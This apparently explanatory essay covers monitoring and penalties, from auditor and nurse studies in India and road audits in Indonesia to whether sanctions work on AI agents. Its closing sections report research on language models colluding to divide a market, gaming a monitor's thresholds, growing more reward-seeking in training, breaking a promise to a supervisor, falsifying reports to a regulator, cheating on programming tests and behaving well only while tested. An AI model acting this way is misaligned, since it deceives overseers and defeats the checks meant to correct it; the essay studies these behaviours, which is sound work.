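The engineers were second-level monitors. Near the end of the experiment, they also visited plants in the old system, where the auditors did not expect them. The auditors there had reported that 7% of plants were above the legal limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but the engineers found that 59% were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported that a plant was within the limit in about 29% of their readings.

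The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting probably remained, since 39% of the particulate readings in the new system were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings at the same plants.

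The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, its plants polluted less than those in the old system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends partly on a few very high readings in the old system, and it falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. They think the high readings are genuine because those plants had a record of violations.

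The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had much less to fear from a truthful report than a very dirty one.

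#### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment can't fully separate the effects of the individual changes, because every plant in the new system received all of them and there were too few plants to test each one separately. The changes also depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would still attract business, even with re-checks. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and take a side payment as well. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, a randomly assigned auditor would still have a reason to invent the readings.

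When the accuracy payments began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants in the new system relative to the others. This separate evidence for the payments is weaker than a randomized comparison, because it depends on nothing else having changed the auditors' reports at the same time.

Higher pay alone probably does not explain why auditors became more honest. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees above the old average, but doing the work properly cost about 26,000 more than not measuring at all. Many auditors therefore made little or no extra profit by becoming honest, so the job was not worth much more to them than before. Duflo and colleagues also cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

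Pollution varies naturally, so readings are hard to guess, and a re-check can expose an invented one even at a clean plant. Duflo and colleagues note that this variation makes re-checks a good substitute for the secret tests in Rahman's contract.

The experiment doesn't show that the engineers would stay honest. Their colleges could not audit these plants themselves, so the colleges weren't competing for the plants' business, but Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors. Two years may have been too short for such collusion to develop.

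### Nurses in Rajasthan

In Udaipur district in Rajasthan, government nurses run small rural health posts that should open six days a week. A survey in 2002–2003 found the posts closed 56% of the time, mostly because the nurse was absent. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo, 2008) describes an attempt to solve this by having different organizations detect and punish absences. Seva Mandir, a local non-governmental organization, recorded the nurses' attendance, and the district's health officials acted as monitors with a duty to penalize absent nurses.

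Seva Mandir had already halved teacher absence in its own schools with a similar scheme. It gave each nurse a tamper-resistant machine that stamped the time and date, and she had to use it three times on each monitored day. A nurse who missed more than half of these days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and if she did so for a second month, she would be suspended.

The main experiment covered health posts with one nurse. Seva Mandir monitored 33 randomly chosen posts on Mondays and left 39 as a comparison group. To measure the results, field officers made unannounced visits and photographed the post, with the nurse if they could find her.

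| Period | Nurses present on Mondays, monitored posts | Nurses present on Mondays, comparison posts |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |
| July 2007 | About 25% | About 35% |

The size of the early gain is uncertain because visits to comparison posts began only in September 2006, but the later collapse is clearer. A second experiment covered 28 posts with two nurses each. At 16 of them, Seva Mandir monitored the more recently hired nurse three days a week. The gain there lasted longer but had also disappeared by the middle of 2007.

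#### How the penalties disappeared

Nurses came to work less often, but the attendance registers didn't show more absences. They showed more "exempt days", on which a nurse supposedly had official work elsewhere, and more days with broken machines. Some machines looked as if someone had thrown them against a wall. A nurse with a broken machine didn't have to stamp until Seva Mandir replaced it, which it couldn't do if she was absent.

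The scheme needed exemptions so that a nurse who spent a day vaccinating children in another village wouldn't lose pay for it. But only the nurses' supervisors at larger health centres could verify the exemptions, and they refused to give the researchers their lists of exempt days. The researchers found that official meetings had not become more frequent. The extra exemptions were for fieldwork such as surveys, which was impossible to check. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the supervisors were either supplying false excuses or accepting excuses that the nurses had made up.

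This resembles the case of the lenient operator, whose monitor stops working because it expects no penalty. The penalties stayed in the rulebook, and officials deducted pay at first, so the nurses had reason to take the threat seriously. They stopped coming as the officials excused more and more absences.

The head of the district had come up with the idea of penalizing nurses, and the health officials probably couldn't refuse. But the officials were the ones who had to face the nurses' complaints. Openly cancelling a scheme that only required nurses to come to work half the time would have been embarrassing. Excusing the absences was easier, and because the officials were following the rules on paper, the head of the district had no grounds for disciplining them.

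Hurwicz thought that voters could control corrupt supervisors, but voters in Udaipur showed little sign of doing so. Villagers could put pressure on the health administration only through their member of the state assembly, who represented many villages with other demands. Few people used the posts anyway. Visitors found fewer than one patient at a time on average, and better attendance by the nurses didn't bring in more patients.

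*Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary of the experiment by the research centre J-PAL, concludes that supervisors quickly undermine incentives if they have any discretion over applying them. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because nobody tried penalizing the supervisors for false exemptions or having an outsider check a sample of the exempt days. It does show that accurate records of absence are not enough when the officials who have to act on them don't want to.

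Those officials may not have thought they were neglecting anything important. *Deal with the Devil* (2014), a presentation about another scheme to monitor health centre staff, reports that the local health officers expected doctors to be present only half the time. These officers ranked their staff without regard to attendance.

### Village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared two kinds of monitor in 608 villages on Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with typically about $8,800 from a national programme. An elected village team bought the materials and hired the workers. The team could steal by billing for rocks that never arrived, or by claiming wages for villagers who had worked for free.

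Normally, a village had about a 4% chance of being audited by the central government's audit agency. Before building began, Olken arranged for 283 villages to learn that they were certain to be audited. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Prosecution was possible in theory but rare.

Separately, Olken tried to get more villagers to monitor the project. The village team had to explain its spending at public meetings before it could receive its later payments. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head could invite mainly supporters. In about two-thirds of the villages, Olken's team distributed 300 or 500 invitations per meeting. In half of those villages, it also handed out anonymous comment forms, and someone read out a summary of the replies at the meeting.

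To measure theft, engineers dug holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors established local prices and wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village team said it had spent. Because some material always gets lost in construction, he also built four short test roads to estimate that loss and allow for it.

| Change | Missing spending without it | Missing spending with it |
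|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Invitations | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Invitations and comment forms, all villages | 25.2% | 22.8% |
| Invitations and comment forms, through schools | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Invitations and comment forms, through neighbourhood heads | 25.2% | 27.8% |

#### What the auditors achieved

Making audits certain reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, or nearly a third. For the roads alone, this result is on the edge of statistical significance, and one way of adjusting for differences between areas reduces the estimate to about five points. The evidence is stronger when Olken includes related work such as drains and retaining walls. Villages that had already had one audit during construction did no better than those still waiting for their first, which suggests that the threat of an audit mattered more than anything the auditors did.

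Making an audit 25 times as likely still left almost a fifth of the money missing. Corruption among the auditors does not seem to be the reason. Olken found that their scores agreed reasonably well with those of his engineers, who worked separately, and villages with better scores for record-keeping had less money missing. The auditors had trouble proving wrongdoing. They reported a problem in 90% of villages, but it was usually procedural, such as missing receipts or a badly kept ledger. Such findings might embarrass a village head but would rarely be enough to convict one.

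The audits seemed to work best where village heads faced an election within two years. Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6% in those villages. Even without a prosecution, a public finding was a more serious threat to a village head who needed votes.

The audits may also have pushed some corruption into hiring for the road, which the auditors didn't check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on it, compared with an average of 30% for all households. Relatives may have been more reliable workers, but Olken finds some evidence that the jobs were favours. For example, relatives of village officials were more likely to get the better-paid jobs.

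#### Why the villagers achieved less

The invitations increased attendance at the meetings by about 40%, and people were more likely to discuss corruption there. But the effect on total missing spending was small enough to be due to chance.

The invitations did reduce the theft of wages. Missing spending on unskilled labour fell from 37% to 18%, while missing spending on materials stayed about the same. Olken argues that a worker who discovers that the village team has claimed his wages can demand the money, whereas the theft of gravel harms the whole village, so each villager can leave the complaint to somebody else. The invitations also had less effect where more of the workers came from outside the village and couldn't attend the meetings, which fits this explanation.

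The comment forms helped only when schoolchildren took them home. When neighbourhood heads distributed them, the replies were more favourable to the project, even though more money was missing. The heads had probably given the forms to people they expected to be friendly. The evidence that the school forms helped is fairly weak, because its statistical significance depends on how Olken adjusts the figures.

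These results all come from one round of road building. Olken warns that auditors who return to the same villages year after year might become easier to bribe, and he suggests rotating them.

### Bribing the punisher in a laboratory

It is hard to tell from field data whether bribery makes people less cooperative, because bribery usually comes with other problems. *Cooperation, Bribery, and the Rule of Law* (Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher, 2023) notes that countries' scores for controlling corruption and for the rule of law are almost perfectly correlated. In a laboratory, experimenters can change one without the other.

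Most of these experiments use a public goods game. Suppose ten people receive $10 each and can put any of it into a common pool, which the experimenter triples and divides equally. If everyone contributes everything, each person ends up with $30. But someone who keeps their $10 while the other nine contribute ends up with $37, so contributions tend to fall as the game goes on.

Contributions recover if players can pay to punish one another. But some contributors leave the punishing to others, the problem Axelrod's metanorm was meant to solve, and some players take revenge on those who punished them. Both problems shrink when the experimenter appoints one player to do all the punishing. Freidin and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski in which participants preferred this arrangement when given the choice.

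Players can bribe a monitor who is appointed to punish them. *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes an experiment that Muthukrishna and three colleagues ran in Canada and published in 2017. Players could keep their money, contribute it to a shared pool or offer it to the leader, who had the power to punish them but could accept the offer instead. Average contributions to the pool were 25% lower than in the same game without bribes.

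Giving the leader more power to punish normally raises contributions, but it lowered them when bribes were possible. Muthukrishna points out that a small bribe from every player can be worth more to the leader than a share of the pool. A leader with more power to punish is more frightening, and so can collect more of these bribes.

The researchers also tried two remedies, transparency and giving the leader a stake in the public good. Both raised contributions when the leader had strong powers or the pool was very productive, though not to the level seen without bribery. When the leader was weak and the pool unproductive, they had no effect or made matters worse. Muthukrishna thinks that transparency can backfire by showing people that everyone else is paying bribes. He is less sure how to interpret the results of giving the leader a stake.

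#### Protecting people who contribute

Freidin and colleagues tested whether the harm from bribery depends on whom the punisher can threaten. Each group of three citizens and an official played 20 rounds. In each round, every citizen received 20 points and chose how many to contribute. Every point contributed gave 0.39 points to each citizen and 0.13 to the official. Citizens then received another 5 points, which in some groups they could offer to the official as a bribe. An official who accepted a citizen's bribe could not punish that citizen in that round.

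The experimenters also varied the official's powers. In some groups, the official could take away no more points than a citizen had withheld from the pool, so citizens who contributed everything could not be punished. In others, the official could punish anyone.

The payoffs favour bribery under both rules. A citizen who keeps all 20 points and pays the bribe ends up 7.2 points better off than one who contributes everything and pays nothing. The official gets 5 points from the bribe but only 2.6 from a full contribution, and must pay 2 points to punish someone. If everyone cared only about points, protecting contributors wouldn't keep the pool funded.

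In the experiment, bribery reduced contributions only when the official could punish people who had contributed a lot. When the rules protected these contributors, bribery did no detectable harm to cooperation, although some citizens who had withheld points still paid bribes. A likely reason for the reduction is that contributing does not protect people who may have to pay a bribe anyway, which is similar to Polinsky and Shavell's argument about extortion.

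The protection was a form of prevention applied to the monitor, since the official couldn't deduct the points. This suggests that a principal who can't stop its monitors from taking bribes should at least try to stop them from punishing the innocent. The file-sharing operator could do this by collecting a fine only if the monitor supplies evidence that others can verify.

A bribable monitor can also be better than none. Freidin and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Abbink, Ryvkin and Serra in which the mere presence of a police officer reduced crime, even if the officer was corrupt.

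These games leave out much of what matters in a real office, such as careers and friendships. They also have no second official to punish the one who takes bribes, so they show how much damage a corrupt monitor can do but not whether penalizing monitors who neglect their duty would prevent it.

### Which link broke?

In Gujarat's old system, the auditors were not independent because they needed the plants' business. The new system largely fixed this, and its remaining weakness was that the regulator was reluctant to punish moderate violations severely. In Rajasthan, detection worked well until nurses began breaking the machines, but the scheme failed mainly because officials became unwilling to punish.

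The Indonesian auditors were independent enough to report problems, but they seldom found evidence of theft that would stand up in court. At the village meetings, few people had a personal reason to look for missing materials, and local leaders could influence who took part. In the laboratory games, the punisher lost its independence as soon as the experimenters allowed bribes.

A principal that spends money strengthening the wrong part of a monitoring system may achieve nothing. In Udaipur, more accurate time clocks would not have brought nurses back to work while their supervisors kept excusing their absences. The Indonesian government could not have made audits more likely, because they were already certain.

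## Do duties and penalties work on AI agents?

The nurses in Rajasthan could lose their pay, and the village heads on Java could lose an election. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little human direction, has no wages or office to lose unless somebody gives it something similar. A principal that appoints one as a monitor therefore has to work out what a penalty would take away, and whether the agent would behave differently to keep it.

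### What a software agent can lose

| Sanction | What it takes away | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Money or tokens in the agent's account | The money is really the owner's, or the agent has no use for it |
| Suspension or removal | Access to the system | The owner can start the same program under another name |
| Lower reputation | Other agents' willingness to deal with it | New names, and partners that keep no records |
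| Low score in training | Nothing, but training changes the agent | The agent may learn to please whoever gives the scores |

Suppose the file-sharing operator's monitor runs on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. If the operator fines the monitor, the company that owns it loses money and has a reason to correct or replace it. But the fine gives the monitor itself a reason to do its checks only if it acts to protect the account the fine is taken from, perhaps because its instructions tell it to maximize profit.

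Dismissal is a weak threat if the monitor's owner can inexpensively bring it back under a new name. To stop the monitor from taking bribes, the operator had to make its post worth 360, so that dismissal would cost that much. If a new name for the same program costs the owner 5, dismissal costs only 5.

Copies cause a related problem, because an owner might run the same monitor in a hundred communities. If each copy has its own record, a ban in one community doesn't affect the other 99 copies. But the owner could lose all hundred posts over one proven bribe if the communities keep a shared record for the owner, a far heavier penalty than any single community could impose.

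Many agents also start each run without memory of the last one, so a monitor that skipped its checks on Monday may not know it did so when the operator penalizes it on Friday. Penalties can still deter such agents, because deterrence depends on what an agent expects, and the operator can describe the penalty and the monitor's past record in the instructions for every run.

A low score in training differs from the other sanctions because the training process changes the agent itself, making low-scoring behaviour less likely. A fine only gives the existing agent a motive to behave differently.

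Before language models, programmers could write the motive to avoid penalties into an agent's code. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier agents that weigh the penalty for a violation and the probability of detection before deciding whether to obey. Penalties affect these agents exactly as a calculation of expected losses predicts, because the agents are programmed to make that calculation.

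Yan and colleagues designed a programming language that can express a monitor's duty. In their example, an agent called Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If Alice is late and has no emergency, another agent, Bob, has two seconds to fine Alice. If Bob fails to, the rules require Bob's removal from the system. The software determines that the removal is due, but Yan and colleagues assume that the surrounding system will carry it out.

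They applied the language to control software for a small yoghurt-filling plant. One agent corrects a valve that pours the wrong amount, and another can stop sending orders to a filling station that keeps making mistakes. The case study assumes that agents always carry out required sanctions, so it doesn't test what happens when a monitor neglects its duty.

### A written rule with and without fines

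Nobody can look inside a language model and find the formula it uses to weigh a fine, so researchers have to test how it behaves. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, did this in a simulated market with two firms, each run by a language model trying to maximize profit. Both firms could make two products, and each was better at making one of them. In every round, the firms chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose.

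The firms could earn more by dividing the market so that each made only one product. In this market, taken from a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, a unit of each product costs 40 for the firm that makes it more cheaply and 50 for the other, and each product's price is 100 minus half its total output. If the firms compete, each earns about 1,444 per round. If each makes only its cheaper product, each can earn 1,800, and customers pay 70 per unit instead of about 63. Lin and colleagues found that language models divided the market without being told to and without exchanging messages.

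Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. The first had no rule. In the second, both firms' instructions included a written ban on dividing the market. In the third, a monitor watched the market and could issue warnings, fines and suspensions. Fines started at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and could rise to 100%, and a suspended firm could not produce anything for several rounds. The researchers scored market division from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

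| | No rule | Written rule only | Rule, monitor and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe division | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average score, two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average score, two Grok-4 Fast firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |

The written rule made little difference on average, though it seemed to help with one model and make matters worse with another. Adding the monitor and fines reduced market division in all six model pairings the researchers tried.

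The size of the fines helps to explain this. A firm gains about 356 per round by dividing the market. For a firm with a profit of 1,800, a 35% fine is about 630, so dividing the market stops being profitable if the firm expects to be fined in at least 56% of rounds. At the top rate of 100%, a fine in one round out of five is enough to make it unprofitable.

The threat of penalties alone did not make the firms comply. The monitor imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. The models seem to have responded more to receiving a penalty, or at least a warning, than to the possibility of a penalty.

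The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the fines. In every round, the monitor told the firms which behaviour it was watching, whether they were under suspicion and how to recover their good standing. The firms under the written rule received no such feedback. A fourth condition with the feedback but no fines would have separated the two effects.

The monitor also looked for some of the same signs that the researchers used to score the results, such as one firm making most of a product. A firm that learned to stay just below the monitor's thresholds would therefore have scored better even if it still limited competition in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds like these.

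For a principal that distrusts its monitors, the experiment's main limitation is that its monitor was a fixed program. The program compared market figures with preset thresholds and applied the sanctions in a published rulebook, without using a language model. It had no reason to save effort and nobody could bribe it, much like the controllable punishers in Brafman and Tennenholtz's work. The experiment is good evidence that reliable enforcement can change how language models behave when they are monitored, but it doesn't test how they behave as monitors.

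The conditions also made penalties more likely to work. The firms could not return under new names, and they kept notes from round to round. Their instructions gave them a reason to increase profit, which fines reduced.

### Models that may pay to punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which language models did the punishing. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and the experimenters multiplied the common pool by 1.6.

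Before contributing, each player chose between two groups, each with its own pool. In one group, players could not reward or punish each other. In the other, each player received another 20 tokens, which it could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing other members. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three from the punished player.

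If all seven players are in the second group, a player that contributes nothing saves 20 tokens and loses about 4.6 from its share of the pool, so it gains about 15.4. The other six can cancel this gain if each spends one token on punishment, which takes 18 from the offender. If only five punish, the offender loses 15 and keeps a small gain. But each of the six would prefer to keep its token and let the others punish.

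The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in a 2006 experiment.

| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Players contributing 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Close to none by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |

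All the models preferred rewards to punishments, whereas people preferred punishments. For Llama and GPT-4o, this may only be because there was hardly anyone to punish, since no player contributed 5 tokens or less. The result for o1-preview is more worrying for a principal, because it used twelve rewards for every punishment even though about half of its choices were to contribute little or nothing. But that ratio comes from a single run, and many of the players had joined the group where punishment was impossible.

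Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasize that models trained to reason at length before answering, such as o1-mini, generally contributed less than the others. The output of some of these models included the argument that contributing nothing would maximize the model's own payoff. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about newer ones. But the pattern is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will be more willing to give up some of its own payoff to enforce rules.

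The game shows only what models do when they are allowed to punish but have no duty to. Nobody penalized players for letting an offender go. The experimenters also shuffled the players' labels every round, so a player couldn't build a reputation for punishing.

Neither experiment therefore tests Boella and van der Torre's scheme. Researchers could test it by replacing the fixed program in the simulated market with a language model, charging the model for each check, planting violations, and penalizing it for those it misses. With the file-sharing operator's figures, a selfish monitor should start checking when the penalty reaches 30. If a model checked equally often at penalties of 10 and 100, something other than the penalty would be determining how often it checked.

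### What training by reward adds

Developers often train language models by having a grader score their answers. The grader is usually another program, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A developer could train a monitor this way by giving it low scores for missed violations and false accusations.

A monitor that does whatever it believes the grader rewards would get the same high scores as one that does what its principal intends. The two behave differently only when the grader rewards something the principal doesn't want, or when no grader is present.

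*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of programming and that users preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. If both copies then wrote programs in the style they believed the grader preferred, they were following the grader rather than the users.

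The researchers did not state the grader's preference in the instructions because a capable model might have recognized this as a test and answered accordingly. The documents described only what people and graders wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They set the grader's preferences against those of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader in all three conflicts. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the models' choices changed much less during training.

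In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

| Version of the model | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
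|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

This evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. But a separate comparison supports the same conclusion. Another organization, Redwood Research, had trained gpt-oss-120b in a way that taught it to cheat on programming tests. In the conflicts involving the grader, the beliefs that Højmark and colleagues gave the models changed the original model's choice of style by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for the model that had learned to cheat.

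These results are partly encouraging for a principal that wants to control a monitor with penalties. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so beliefs about rewards can strongly affect a model's behaviour. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a model at work as a kind of grader. In a chain of monitors, the second-level monitor could act as the first one's grader.

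The principal then depends on the second-level monitor's judgement. Suppose the file-sharing operator trains its monitor on scores from a second-level monitor that looks only at file names, and a member offers noise labelled as a film. The first monitor may be able to tell that the file is noise, but it gets a better score for reporting that the member is sharing, so training would teach it to agree with the second-level monitor's mistake.

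Højmark and colleagues expect such a model to behave worse when nobody is grading it, because it has no one to please. Their experiments don't establish this, since they varied what the models believed the grader wanted but not whether the models believed a grader was present. If Højmark and colleagues are right, a monitor shaped by penalties would resemble the selfish monitor that skips every check it recognizes as safe to skip.

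### Legal duties without legal personhood

Some lawyers want to give AI agents legal duties. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law should treat a sufficiently capable agent as a "legal actor". Its actions would count as its own, and it would have duties but would not need any rights. They point out that the law already gives some people, such as young children, many rights but few duties.

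One objection is that an AI agent is a tool, and we blame the person who stabs someone, not the knife. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Another objection is that many legal duties depend on intent, and that programs have no intentions. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the law could treat an intention as a disposition to pursue some result, whether or not the agent has any experiences.

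O'Keefe and colleagues are mainly concerned about agents that work for governments. A human official may refuse an illegal order for fear of prison. An AI agent has no such fear, and might follow the order unless breaking the law would get its principal into trouble. They call such agents "AI henchmen" and compare them to American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because of what will happen to him if he breaks it. They want developers to build agents that treat the law as a reason in itself, which is closer to Hart's view of how law guides people.

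The proposal therefore gives the agent the duty to obey the law but places most of the penalties on the people who develop, possess, deploy or use an agent that isn't designed to obey it. Under Kelsen's definition, the agent would have a legal duty only if someone were also required to sanction the agent itself. Boella and van der Torre's definition also requires the agent to dislike the sanction.

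Penalizing the people behind AI agents can also be difficult. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who starts a company with AI agents instead of employees and lets them act without supervision. The agents have no legal personhood, and if they break the law, it may be hard to hold the founder liable. O'Keefe and colleagues add that violations by sophisticated agents may be hard to detect, that a company may not have enough assets to pay, and that governments are often immune from lawsuits.

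Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, suggests giving an AI agent a separate fund so that sanctions fall on the agent itself. Spanish law already does something similar for investment funds and communities of flat owners. These are not legal persons, but they have their own tax numbers and assets, and courts can fine them in their own name. An agent's fund might hold money or prepaid computing time. A regulator could also withdraw the agent's licence to operate.

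A fund would make sure there was money to take, but its size would limit the penalty. Suppose an agent's fund holds 100,000 euros, its owner is not liable for anything more, and the authorities detect one violation in ten. The expected loss from a violation is then at most 10,000 euros, so an owner who cares only about money would gain from any violation worth more than that. A regulator could deal with this by requiring larger funds for agents that can do more damage, or by making the owner liable as well.

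The fund also gives the agent no reason to care about losing it. Hernandez Delgado discusses a draft proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil to create one. A trusted intermediary would sign a contract to receive a benefit from someone else if the agent performs well, and would promise to pass that benefit on to the agent in whatever form it wants. The agent couldn't enforce this promise in court, so its motive would depend on trusting the intermediary, who might also need monitoring.

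The content of the duties is another problem. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may be inadequate for agents that act much faster or on a much larger scale. For instance, a human monitor does no harm by downloading a file from each member to test it, but a program that did this every second could make the network unusable.

An agent might also follow the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. Hernandez Delgado argues that an agent can avoid this only by understanding what the law is for, which requires the kind of judgement about values that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid. They prefer law as a standard because it comes from a public process and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. Hernandez Delgado accepts much of the legal case but finds no technical reason to think developers can make agents follow laws more reliably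 than values.

Penalties after the fact may fail, so O'Keefe and colleagues propose testing agents before deploying them in high-stakes government roles, and refusing to deploy those that don't reliably obey the law. Hernandez Delgado worries mainly that an agent could pass by obeying the law only during the test. The promise-breaking experiment shows how easily an examiner might be misled. The late version of o3 that believed honesty was rewarded kept its promise in nine runs out of ten, and an examiner who saw only those runs would probably have called it honest.
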